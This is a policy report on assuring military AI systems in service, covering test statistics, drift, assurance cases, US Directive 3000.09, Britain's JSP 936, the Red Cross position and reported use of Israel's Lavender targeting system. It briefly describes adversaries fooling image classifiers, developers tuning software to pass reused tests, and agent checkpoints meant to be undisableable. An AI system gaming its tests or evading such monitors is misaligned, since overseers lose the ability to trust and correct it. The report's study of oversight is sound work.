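# Assuring Military AI Systems in Use: Training, Monitoring and Incident Records Compared with Procedural Rules

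## What it means to assure a military AI system in use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer unmanned aircraft, rank possible targets and, increasingly, answer staff officers' questions in plain language. They control these systems mainly through procedures. Lawyers review a new weapon, a senior official approves it, rules of engagement limit when troops may fire, and often a person must make the final decision. Each of these is a *procedural safeguard*, a rule about who must approve, review or decide something.

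A rule that an officer must approve each strike settles who answers for it. The rule does not make the software more accurate or give the officer any idea how often the software is wrong. That takes *assurance*, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what it should and avoid what it must not do, in the conditions where people use it. An *assurance measure* is a technical or organisational measure that shapes, watches or records how a system and its operators perform. Examples include operator training, continuous monitoring, automatic safety limits, and the logging and investigation of incidents. This report covers *fielded systems*, which units hold and use in real operations, not systems still in development or testing.

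The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), by a committee advising the Department of the Air Force (DAF), deliberately uses "justified confidence" in place of "trust". The committee explained that aircrews have long trusted new aircraft because of seventy years of disciplined flight testing, and that this trust is all or nothing. AI has no such record, so its users have to build confidence gradually. The committee also adopted a definition from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. A system is trustworthy if it dependably does its job, dependably does nothing undesirable, and will dependably be used by people who employ it correctly. An armed force therefore has to assure the operators as well as the technology, because even an accurate classifier is not trustworthy if its crew misreads the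 display.

Rules and measures overlap, because a rule can require a measure such as monitoring. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made assurance one of four pillars of US policy on AI in national security, and defined controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it. Actual monitoring depends on staff, data links and money, and the memorandum is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

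### Weapons, decision support and language models

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on such weapons. These weapons are older than the current debate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s.

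A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for people to decide on, but does not fire weapons itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should still be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some merit, since a bad recommendation can kill people, as a faulty missile can. But an autonomous weapon can do harm by its own action, while a decision-support system does harm only when a person lets its error through, so that person's training and workload also matter.

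General-purpose language models fit neither category well. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to write, summarise and reason about almost anything, not to perform a single military task. The same model may summarise a maintenance manual and later compare strike options, which makes it a decision-support system even if nobody bought it as one. These models are already widely used. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, set out to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

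*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the Department of Defense's operational testing of AI. It explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

### Why passing a test does not settle the matter

Militaries test new equipment in two ways. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, typical users try out the complete system in realistic conditions. In the traditional American sequence, a system that passes both goes to an operational unit, which has worked well for aircraft.

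A target-recognition system that completes 300 independent trials without a failure could still fail in about 1% of its uses. If the system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any number *n* of clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

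A system that completes 300 test trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an armed force then used the system 13,000 times, a 1% rate would mean about 130 failures. The true number may be zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Testers would need about 39,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 13,000 uses.

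Even the figure of 130 holds only if the trials are independent and use resembles the tests. Three hundred frames of the same truck from one flight are closer to a single trial, and use in war tends to differ from the tests.

The National Academies committee said that fielded models are certain to meet situations absent from their training data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain and then used in a jungle. If a tenth of those 13,000 uses take place in snow and none of the trials did, the trials set no bound for those 1,300 uses.

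Retraining a model or replacing it with a newer one produces an untested system. Under the Department of War's strategy, the latest commercial models should be in service within 30 days of their public release, and officials must remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that program offices had weak or absent direction on when to retrain a model and how to handle a decline in its performance.

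*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, points out that a system that must be recertified from scratch after every change cannot keep pace with weekly updates. It recommends keeping the evidence current with a tool that writes a time-stamped assurance record at every patch. These records help an auditor see what changed, but someone still has to check whether the patched system works. Testers can rerun old trials on the new version with little effort, but developers may by then have tuned the software to pass them. The Pentagon's 2024 manual has a sensible safeguard against this, an independent set of test data that developers never get and that should grow over time.

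The 3/*n* bound assumes that failures happen by chance, but an enemy will look for ways to cause them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers that small changes to the pixels can fool, and decision aids that an opponent might feed deceptive data. Once the enemy has found a trick that works, the failure rate depends partly on how often they use it.

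Tests measure a system together with the testers' habits, and operators may behave differently. A test crew is looking for faults, while a unit in its third week of combat has other priorities and may accept the system's recommendations faster or apply them to a task the testers never tried.

Engineers use the word *drift* for a change in a fielded system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, surroundings or software. Drift can occur without a fault in the ordinary sense, because the inputs or surroundings can change while the code is still the code that passed the test.

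### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. An imaginary brigade has a small drone whose software marks armoured vehicles on a video feed, and the operator decides what to do about them.

- **Claim:** by day, over open desert, the software marks no more than about one civilian truck in a hundred as an armoured vehicle.
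- **Argument:** the trials took place in those conditions and were independent of one another; the brigade's drones run the version that the testers tried; ordinary crews can read the display correctly.
- **Evidence:** the log of 300 trials with civilian trucks, none of them mismarked; the record of software versions; the results of an exercise with soldiers from the brigade.

Writing the assurance down this way makes it easier to see when it no longer holds. If the brigade is sent to a forest in winter, the trials no longer match the conditions, and if the manufacturer's new model is installed, the version record no longer matches the trials. A signed approval would not show either change.

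An assurance case can also mislead. The people who write it usually want the system fielded, and a neat argument can rest on weak evidence. To offset the developers' optimism, Browne and Bailey would have an independent team do the assessment. Another partial remedy is to link the case to a check that keeps running while the system is in use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of mostly civilian practice, describes an automotive system called SMIRK whose developers linked its safety case to a detector for inputs unlike the training data. For the brigade, such a detector might raise an alarm when the system first encounters a snowy treeline.

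The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) already recommends assurance cases and testing after acceptance, among other methods. It also warns that the performance of "black box" components is unknown in untested scenarios. But program managers can choose whether to follow the guidebook.

### The 2025 assurance framework

Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built a process around the assurance case. The top-level claim is always that, for as long as the system exists and operates within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Developers break this down into smaller claims that they can support with evidence.

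The process has three phases. In the first, *prepare for assurance*, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, write the claims, and draw up an assurance plan. The plan must also cover the period after fielding, including who will collect data and how the organisation will deal with incidents. In the second, *establish assurance*, developers test the system, analyse the results, fix the problems they find and test again, until the responsible people accept the case for the top-level claim.

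*Maintain assurance* begins when the system goes into service, and is the part that distinguishes the framework from a one-time approval. A fielded system keeps its assured status only while it stays within its scope, remains effective and carries acceptable risks. Someone therefore has to monitor its performance and surroundings for signs of drift or mishap, gather operators' complaints and reports of failures, and make sure that every unit runs the correct version. Retraining the model counts as a modification that needs review. If the plan calls for refresher training of operators, skipping it is also a lapse in assurance.

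Three things trigger a reassessment:

- a date in the plan, since reassessment has to happen at regular intervals;
- a major change to the system;
- the discovery of a possible risk that nobody had anticipated.

A finding can return the system to either earlier phase. The brigade's move to the winter forest would require rewriting the claim, because the scope has changed. A new recognition model for the same desert might require new trials but no change to the claim.

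The weakness of the process Kapusta and colleagues propose is how much it leaves to others. It sets no acceptable level of risk or performance, prescribes no test methods and assigns no roles, and they concede that practical use needs more detail. The paper reports no system that has gone through the process. A program manager under pressure could call a new model a minor change without breaking the process as written.

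A plan to maintain assurance is of little use to a unit that cannot carry it out. In 2023, the National Academies committee reviewed the Air Force's existing process and found that the operational units receiving an AI model had no capacity, requirement or infrastructure to monitor, retrain or recertify it, and no personnel trained to do so. Commercial tools for this work often rely on a fast, constant data connection, which units near the front may not have.

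### A readiness scale for AI

Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, start instead from Technology Readiness Levels, the scale defence agencies have long used to grade new technology from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operations). The scale suits hardware, but an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training data, because the scale does not grade the data or the model's users.

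They propose to add five criteria, each a gate that the system has to pass:

| Criterion | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to commanders' goals and the rules of engagement, even in unusual situations? |
| Justified confidence | Do the test results, including stress tests, support relying on it for this mission? |
| Governance | Is there version control, a way to shut it down, and logging that can prompt a new evaluation? |
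| Data readiness | Do the training and test data cover the terrain, seasons and enemy tactics it will meet? |
| Human readiness | Have operators trained with it, and do they know when it tends to fail? |

Leaders could still field a system that falls short on one criterion if the need were urgent, but they would have a written record of the shortfall. That seems to be the proposal's most useful feature. Browne and Bailey largely admit its drawbacks: alignment is partly a matter of judgement, governance can turn into box-ticking, and operators can't train properly until the real system or a good simulator exists, which is late. They also give no pass marks.

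The analogy with readiness levels has its own problem, because hardware that reaches a level normally stays there. Browne and Bailey themselves note that an AI system ready at deployment can later become "un-ready", so its grade would need an expiry date or the kind of continuing reassessment that Kapusta and colleagues describe.

### What each kind of measure is for

**Training** addresses errors in how people use a system. The best-known error is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Browne and Bailey also point to the opposite error, in which operators distrust a system so much that they ignore good advice. Training should show a crew where the system is reliable and where it is not, which requires practice on cases the system gets wrong.

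Monitoring is meant to catch drift. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tracking changes in the inputs and, on the output side, incidents and how often operators override the system. These numbers need interpretation, since an override rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

**Automatic limits** guard against dangerous actions that happen too fast for a person to stop. A *run-time monitor* is a separate, simpler component that checks a system's behaviour during operation and overrides the system when it is about to cross a set limit. For AI agents, which can send messages and operate other software, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. Someone must be able to state the limit in advance, which is easy for a minimum altitude but not for a rule such as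 "do not mistake a bus for a missile launcher".

**Records and investigation** help prevent failures from happening again. Reliability engineers analyze incident reports, take corrective action, and compare the failure rate before and after the fix. Good logs also let investigators study a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and that leaves no wreckage to examine.

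## US Directive 3000.09: approval, legal review and human judgment

The United States uses a formal procedure to decide whether its armed forces should have a particular weapon, a question that training, monitoring, automatic limits and records do not settle. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out whose approval the armed services need and what they must show to get it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023.

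In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. That deadline passed on 3 September. Just Security treated the update as pending in July, and later news coverage does not report a new text. The Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it, but the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can confirm. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire on American troops.

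### Which weapons need senior approval

The need for approval depends mainly on who picks the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, so a drone that an operator sends after one is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last ten kilometres. The same drone is autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a given model, because a model is not a specific target group.

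Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. The directive also exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against fast or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by disabling its electronics.

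The first exemption exists because no crew can approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. But such weapons can still kill the wrong people. In 2003, units operating the Patriot, an air-defence missile of this kind, shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approvals, and commanders need senior approval to use them outside the exempt role.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems not to cover a stand-alone program that ranks targets for human planners. A House bill would bring such software under the directive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

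Three senior officials must approve all other autonomous weapons twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which starts roughly when early research ends and the Pentagon commits to engineering a product.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
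| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action, and show that developers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| Monitoring | Not yet required | A monitoring regime is in place for changes in surroundings, data and use |

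A working group from the policy, legal, testing and other offices supports the three officials. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the directive, told Breaking Defense that the group's job was to put "the paper package together" for the people who decide.

In cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) counts this among the policy's significant loopholes. Under the 2012 version, the legal review could not be waived, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) noted, but the 2023 text drops that exception. However, other parts of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, also require the services to review a weapon's legality, test it and monitor it. A waiver seems to remove the senior officials' check that a service has done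 these things, while the service still has to do them.

Nobody outside the government can tell how well the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon met the criteria or that officials had waived the review whenever one did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the process "incredibly rigorous". That fairly describes the requirements on paper,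 but there is no public record of the review stopping or changing a weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target, and then launching the weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, although many people read it that way, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level could differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

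There is a good case for this flexibility. An officer who spends a day studying a stretch of open sea before sending out a radar-hunting drone may exercise more judgment than one who approves twenty recommendations in an hour, but a rule that counted approvals would favour the second officer. However, the directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time or amount of information for a decision, so it's hard to see how a reviewer could prove that a weapon had failed the requirement.

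Other provisions are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The display must make clear which actions the operator and the system each perform, show the system's status, and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off. Engineers can fly a weapon to the edge of its permitted area to see whether it stops, and test whether soldiers understand the display.

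### Legal review of a weapon that changes

The legal reviews in the table continue a practice older than the directive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, and it reviews weapons under its own rules, which date from 1974.

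Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for biological weapons. They then consider whether it would by its nature cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an artillery shell, the answers depend on physical properties that change little after the review. If a weapon uses a trained model to recognise targets, whether its users can direct it at a military target depends on how often the model mistakes a civilian object for a military one, and an update or a change of season can alter that rate.

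Suppose lawyers cleared an armed version of the imaginary brigade's drone, and the manufacturer then issued a new recognition model every month. The directive also requires the services to review the legality of a "modification", so in principle the lawyers would have to review the drone again each time. The directive does not specify how large a software change must be to count as a modification, and no legal office could repeat a full review for every patch.

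Senior review has a similar gap. A modified weapon needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval. The service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it, and a service in a hurry has a reason to judge the difference insubstantial. The working group doesn't advise on whether the weapon needs approval unless asked.

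Lawyers could approve a set of limits instead of a version of the software. They might permit certain targets in certain terrain, with a maximum error rate. Engineers would test each new model against those limits, and the lawyers would repeat their review if a model failed or a commander wanted to use the weapon elsewhere. The legal review would stay valid only while the testing continued.

### What the directive requires besides approval

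Directive 3000.09 requires testing and training as well as approvals. The testing requirements cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, after changes to a system, check that critical safety features have not degraded. The services must certify that operators have trained on a system's capabilities and the tactics for using it, and must review that training periodically.

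According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the original, so the drafters were evidently thinking about assurance.

The directive also covers monitoring after fielding. The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, sets standards for the data that programs collect in service. On paper, the Department of Defense already requires much of what Kapusta and colleagues recommend under "maintain assurance".

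The directive requires less after a weapon is fielded. Before fielding, three officials outside the service must verify that a monitoring regime exists. Afterwards, the service does the monitoring itself, in coordination with two Pentagon offices. Unlike the process of Kapusta and colleagues, the directive sets no date for a reassessment. It sets no failure rate at which a unit must stop using a weapon. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, but does not specify those levels. It has no procedure of its own for investigating accidents or near misses, although other Pentagon rules cover mishaps in general.

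There is little public evidence on whether the services carry out these duties, and what exists is not reassuring. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors then used the Pentagon's 2021 responsible AI tenets, which encourage monitoring, to survey officials on ten AI projects, and that officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that any service has broken the directive, but it suggests that the people building these systems often don't plan for monitoring early.

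### The case for procedure

Three identifiable officials accept a weapon's risk when they sign its approval, and a commander who uses it outside the approved role breaks a rule. If the weapon kills the wrong people, Congress or a military court has someone to question. A good monitoring log might show exactly what the software did, but not who had the authority to accept the risk.

Officials can also stop a project before it does any harm. The directive's flow chart includes the outcome "Do not develop or field the system", and the first decision comes before the Pentagon has spent most of the money. Monitoring can lead officials to take a weapon out of use only after units have it. The prospect of a review probably affects design too, because engineers have a reason to build a usable off switch if they know officials will check for one. A list of rejected weapons would not show this effect,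 so the absence of known rejections is weaker evidence against the review than it looks.

A senior policy official can weigh harms that are hard or impossible to measure in a trial, and can refuse approval because of them. Gallego warned in his letter, for example, that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace, and test flights cannot show how likely that is. Other examples are the danger that a weapon's quick reaction turns a border skirmish into a war, and the moral objection to letting software decide that a person should die.

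Two rounds of approval and a working group also cost very little compared with tens of thousands of test trials, and a rule about who may authorise a weapon works without a data link. The main drawback is delay. Hegseth complained in January that the department ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". But clear rules can save time, because a program manager who knows the criteria can work towards them. The Arms Control Association described the 2023 text as, among other things, a road map for getting autonomous weapons approved.

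I think the best argument for the directive to give a sceptical program manager is that it makes approval depend on assurance. A service that would rather not pay for monitoring or operator training must still show three officials that it has both before it can field the weapon.

### The case against relying on it

All of this happens at a few points in a weapon's life, while units may use the weapon thousands of times in between.

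Suppose a weapon's software mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones when officials approve it, and 5% a year later, after the fighting has moved to a different region. Someone who checked 200 encounters with civilian trucks, and raised an alarm at six or more mistakes, would catch the change about 94% of the time. At the original 1% rate, the same check would give a false alarm about 2% of the time. Both figures come from the binomial distribution and assume that the mistakes are independent. The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to find out what each truck really was, which is slow and sometimes dangerous in a war. If nobody does, the unit may learn of the fivefold rise only from an accident.

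Approval can also encourage misplaced confidence. A soldier who hears that senior officials have reviewed a weapon may reasonably assume that it works where the unit is fighting, even if the officials' evidence came from somewhere else.

Finally, the same department writes, applies, waives and revises the directive, mostly out of public view. The White House wants the revised text to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the Secretary of War can decide which barriers are unnecessary. The same objection applies to assurance measures, since a secretary can close a monitoring office as easily as shorten a review. An outside body with access to the records could guard against both actions, but the directive does not create one.

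### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) contain the ministry's internal rules and guidance, and the first part of JSP 936 is mandatory. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to targeting software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover because the software is not a weapon.

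Much of JSP 936 is procedural. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, project teams must assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Legal review continues alongside these steps, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds Britain because it has ratified the treaty.

The requirements also continue after a system enters service. Teams have to keep checking that it performs as intended in the conditions where people use it, control changes to its models and data, and keep its users competent. Under these requirements, retraining a model is a normal event to plan for, whereas Directive 3000.09 mostly treats change as a reason to ask whether an old approval still holds.

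The British rules share the American weakness in enforcement. The organisation that wants the system does much of the checking, and JSP 936 sets no common level of performance below which a system must leave service. The British rules' wider coverage is a clear advantage, particularly for decision-support systems. The ministry has published little that would show whether British units monitor their systems any better than American ones.

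### The Red Cross position and the states' reply

Under both sets of rules, an autonomous weapon can be acceptable, given enough evidence and the right approvals. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of war, disagrees about some weapons. In May 2021 it called on states to adopt new binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

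The ICRC proposed restrictions on the remaining autonomous weapons. States would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, for instance by keeping them away from places where there are civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time and switch it off.

Unpredictability is partly a lack of evidence, so more testing in more conditions could take a weapon outside the ban on unpredictable weapons. No test result would lift the ban on targeting people. The ICRC's legal reason for that ban is that attacking a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is unlawful, and recognising one depends on context that sensors easily miss. That reason would weaken if machines became better than frightened young soldiers at recognising surrender. The ICRC's ethical reason, that people should not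 hand decisions about life and death to sensors and software, would remain.

The United States, Russia and India are among the states that have resisted a new treaty. They mainly argue that existing law is sufficient because it forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so a truly unpredictable weapon is already illegal. The United States has also argued that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, a benefit that would be lost under a ban.

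A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to define. Just Security notes that the term has no settled meaning, and that a loosely worded ban might cover a ship's missile defences while a narrow one would encourage relabelling to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records a growing number of states and organisations that want regulation or a ban, but US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and some American defence leaders have said they may have to build them if competitors do.

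The reply is fairly strong against the ban on unpredictable weapons if states review their weapons honestly and repeat the reviews as the software changes. That is a lot to assume, because most of these reviews are secret. The reply is weaker against the ban on targeting people, because existing law permits attacks on enemy soldiers, while the ICRC objects on ethical grounds to software choosing which of them to kill.

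## Israel's Lavender system: human approval as the main check

Directive 3000.09 and the Red Cross proposals deal with weapons that select their own targets. Lavender, which Israel's military has reportedly used in Gaza, is a decision-support system. It rated people by how likely they were to be militants. According to officers who used it, an officer's approval of each attack was almost the only check on whether the program had picked the right person. The military denies this. Both sides agree that a person had to approve every strike but disagree about what the approval involved.

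### What the officers described

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war that followed 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against the person, find his address and find out when he was there. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relayed the officers' interviews with the Guardian, reports that several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. This process was feasible for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, and it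 had not routinely tracked junior members.

Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a set of known militants and a much larger population of unknown status. The algorithm learns which characteristics distinguish the known militants, then scores everyone else by their resemblance to them. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, suggests characteristics for a very similar system, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target.

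About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system about 90% accurate. Abraham reported that the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was for the officer to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

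A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, did dozens of these checks a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond his stamp of approval. Sixty such checks take only 20 minutes, so they seem to have been short mainly because the army required so little. The check could not catch what B. considered the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

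Officers also had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill, but they said software did most of this work too. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If that share was half, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten. Nobody watched the house to check how many people were still there.

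### What the 90% figure covers

Checking a random sample was sensible. If it contained 300 people, sampling error alone would leave the true accuracy between about 86% and 93%. The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem. The check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

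The threshold also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that broader definitions sometimes included police and civil defence staff. The 90% figure applies at best to the threshold in use when the sample was taken. Lowering the threshold undermines the earlier test much as installing a new model would, and none of the officers described a second sample.

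### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected these claims in *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, stating that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it gives analysts current information on members of armed groups. They also said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack.

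IDF directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the legal definitions and the IDF's additional restrictions. For each target, the military must also assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. The IDF said that it does not make these assessments by category, does not strike when the expected harm is excessive, and has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

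Much of this statement concerns what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be partly true, since units under pressure can stop following a rule that is still officially in force. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

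But the officers said the army had dropped the requirement to check the intelligence on junior targets, which contradicts the IDF's position that an independent examination is always required.

The denial that any software predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions, which supports the military's position on approval, at least as a description of policy before the war.

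### What later work has and hasn't settled

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, as Abraham's sources had said. It also found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The data seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm, which makes the officers' complaints about the civilian estimates more plausible. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where forces used the tools, or how far they combined them with other intelligence, so the officers' accounts are still the only evidence for the 20-second and 90% figures.

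The Guardian's article adds little independent support because it quotes the same interviews. In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), a legal scholar and a computer scientist argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war, but they too rely on journalism for important facts about the system. Abraham and Szor's documentary *NAZA* (2026) presents more testimony about Israeli targeting, including interviews with 24 intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's article *NAZA*. Having that many witnesses makes it less likely that the first six were outliers, though Abraham helped gather both sets of testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access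 to its systems.

Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One officer, E., said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than the first two weeks, and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the lists were most widely used a few weeks in. If E. is right, the mass strikes ended at about the time the automatic adoption began. B., however, spoke of thousands of people killed from automated lists. The 37,000 that B. gave as Lavender's peak refers to potential targets, not strikes or deaths, and there is no public count of strikes that relied on a score nobody had examined.

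### Formal and effective approval

Approval is *formal* when an authorised person agrees to a strike beforehand. It is *effective* only if that person is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one, which requires evidence beyond the software's score, time to read it and the freedom to refuse. According to the officers, strikes on junior targets received formal approval but very little effective approval, while the military's account is that they received both.

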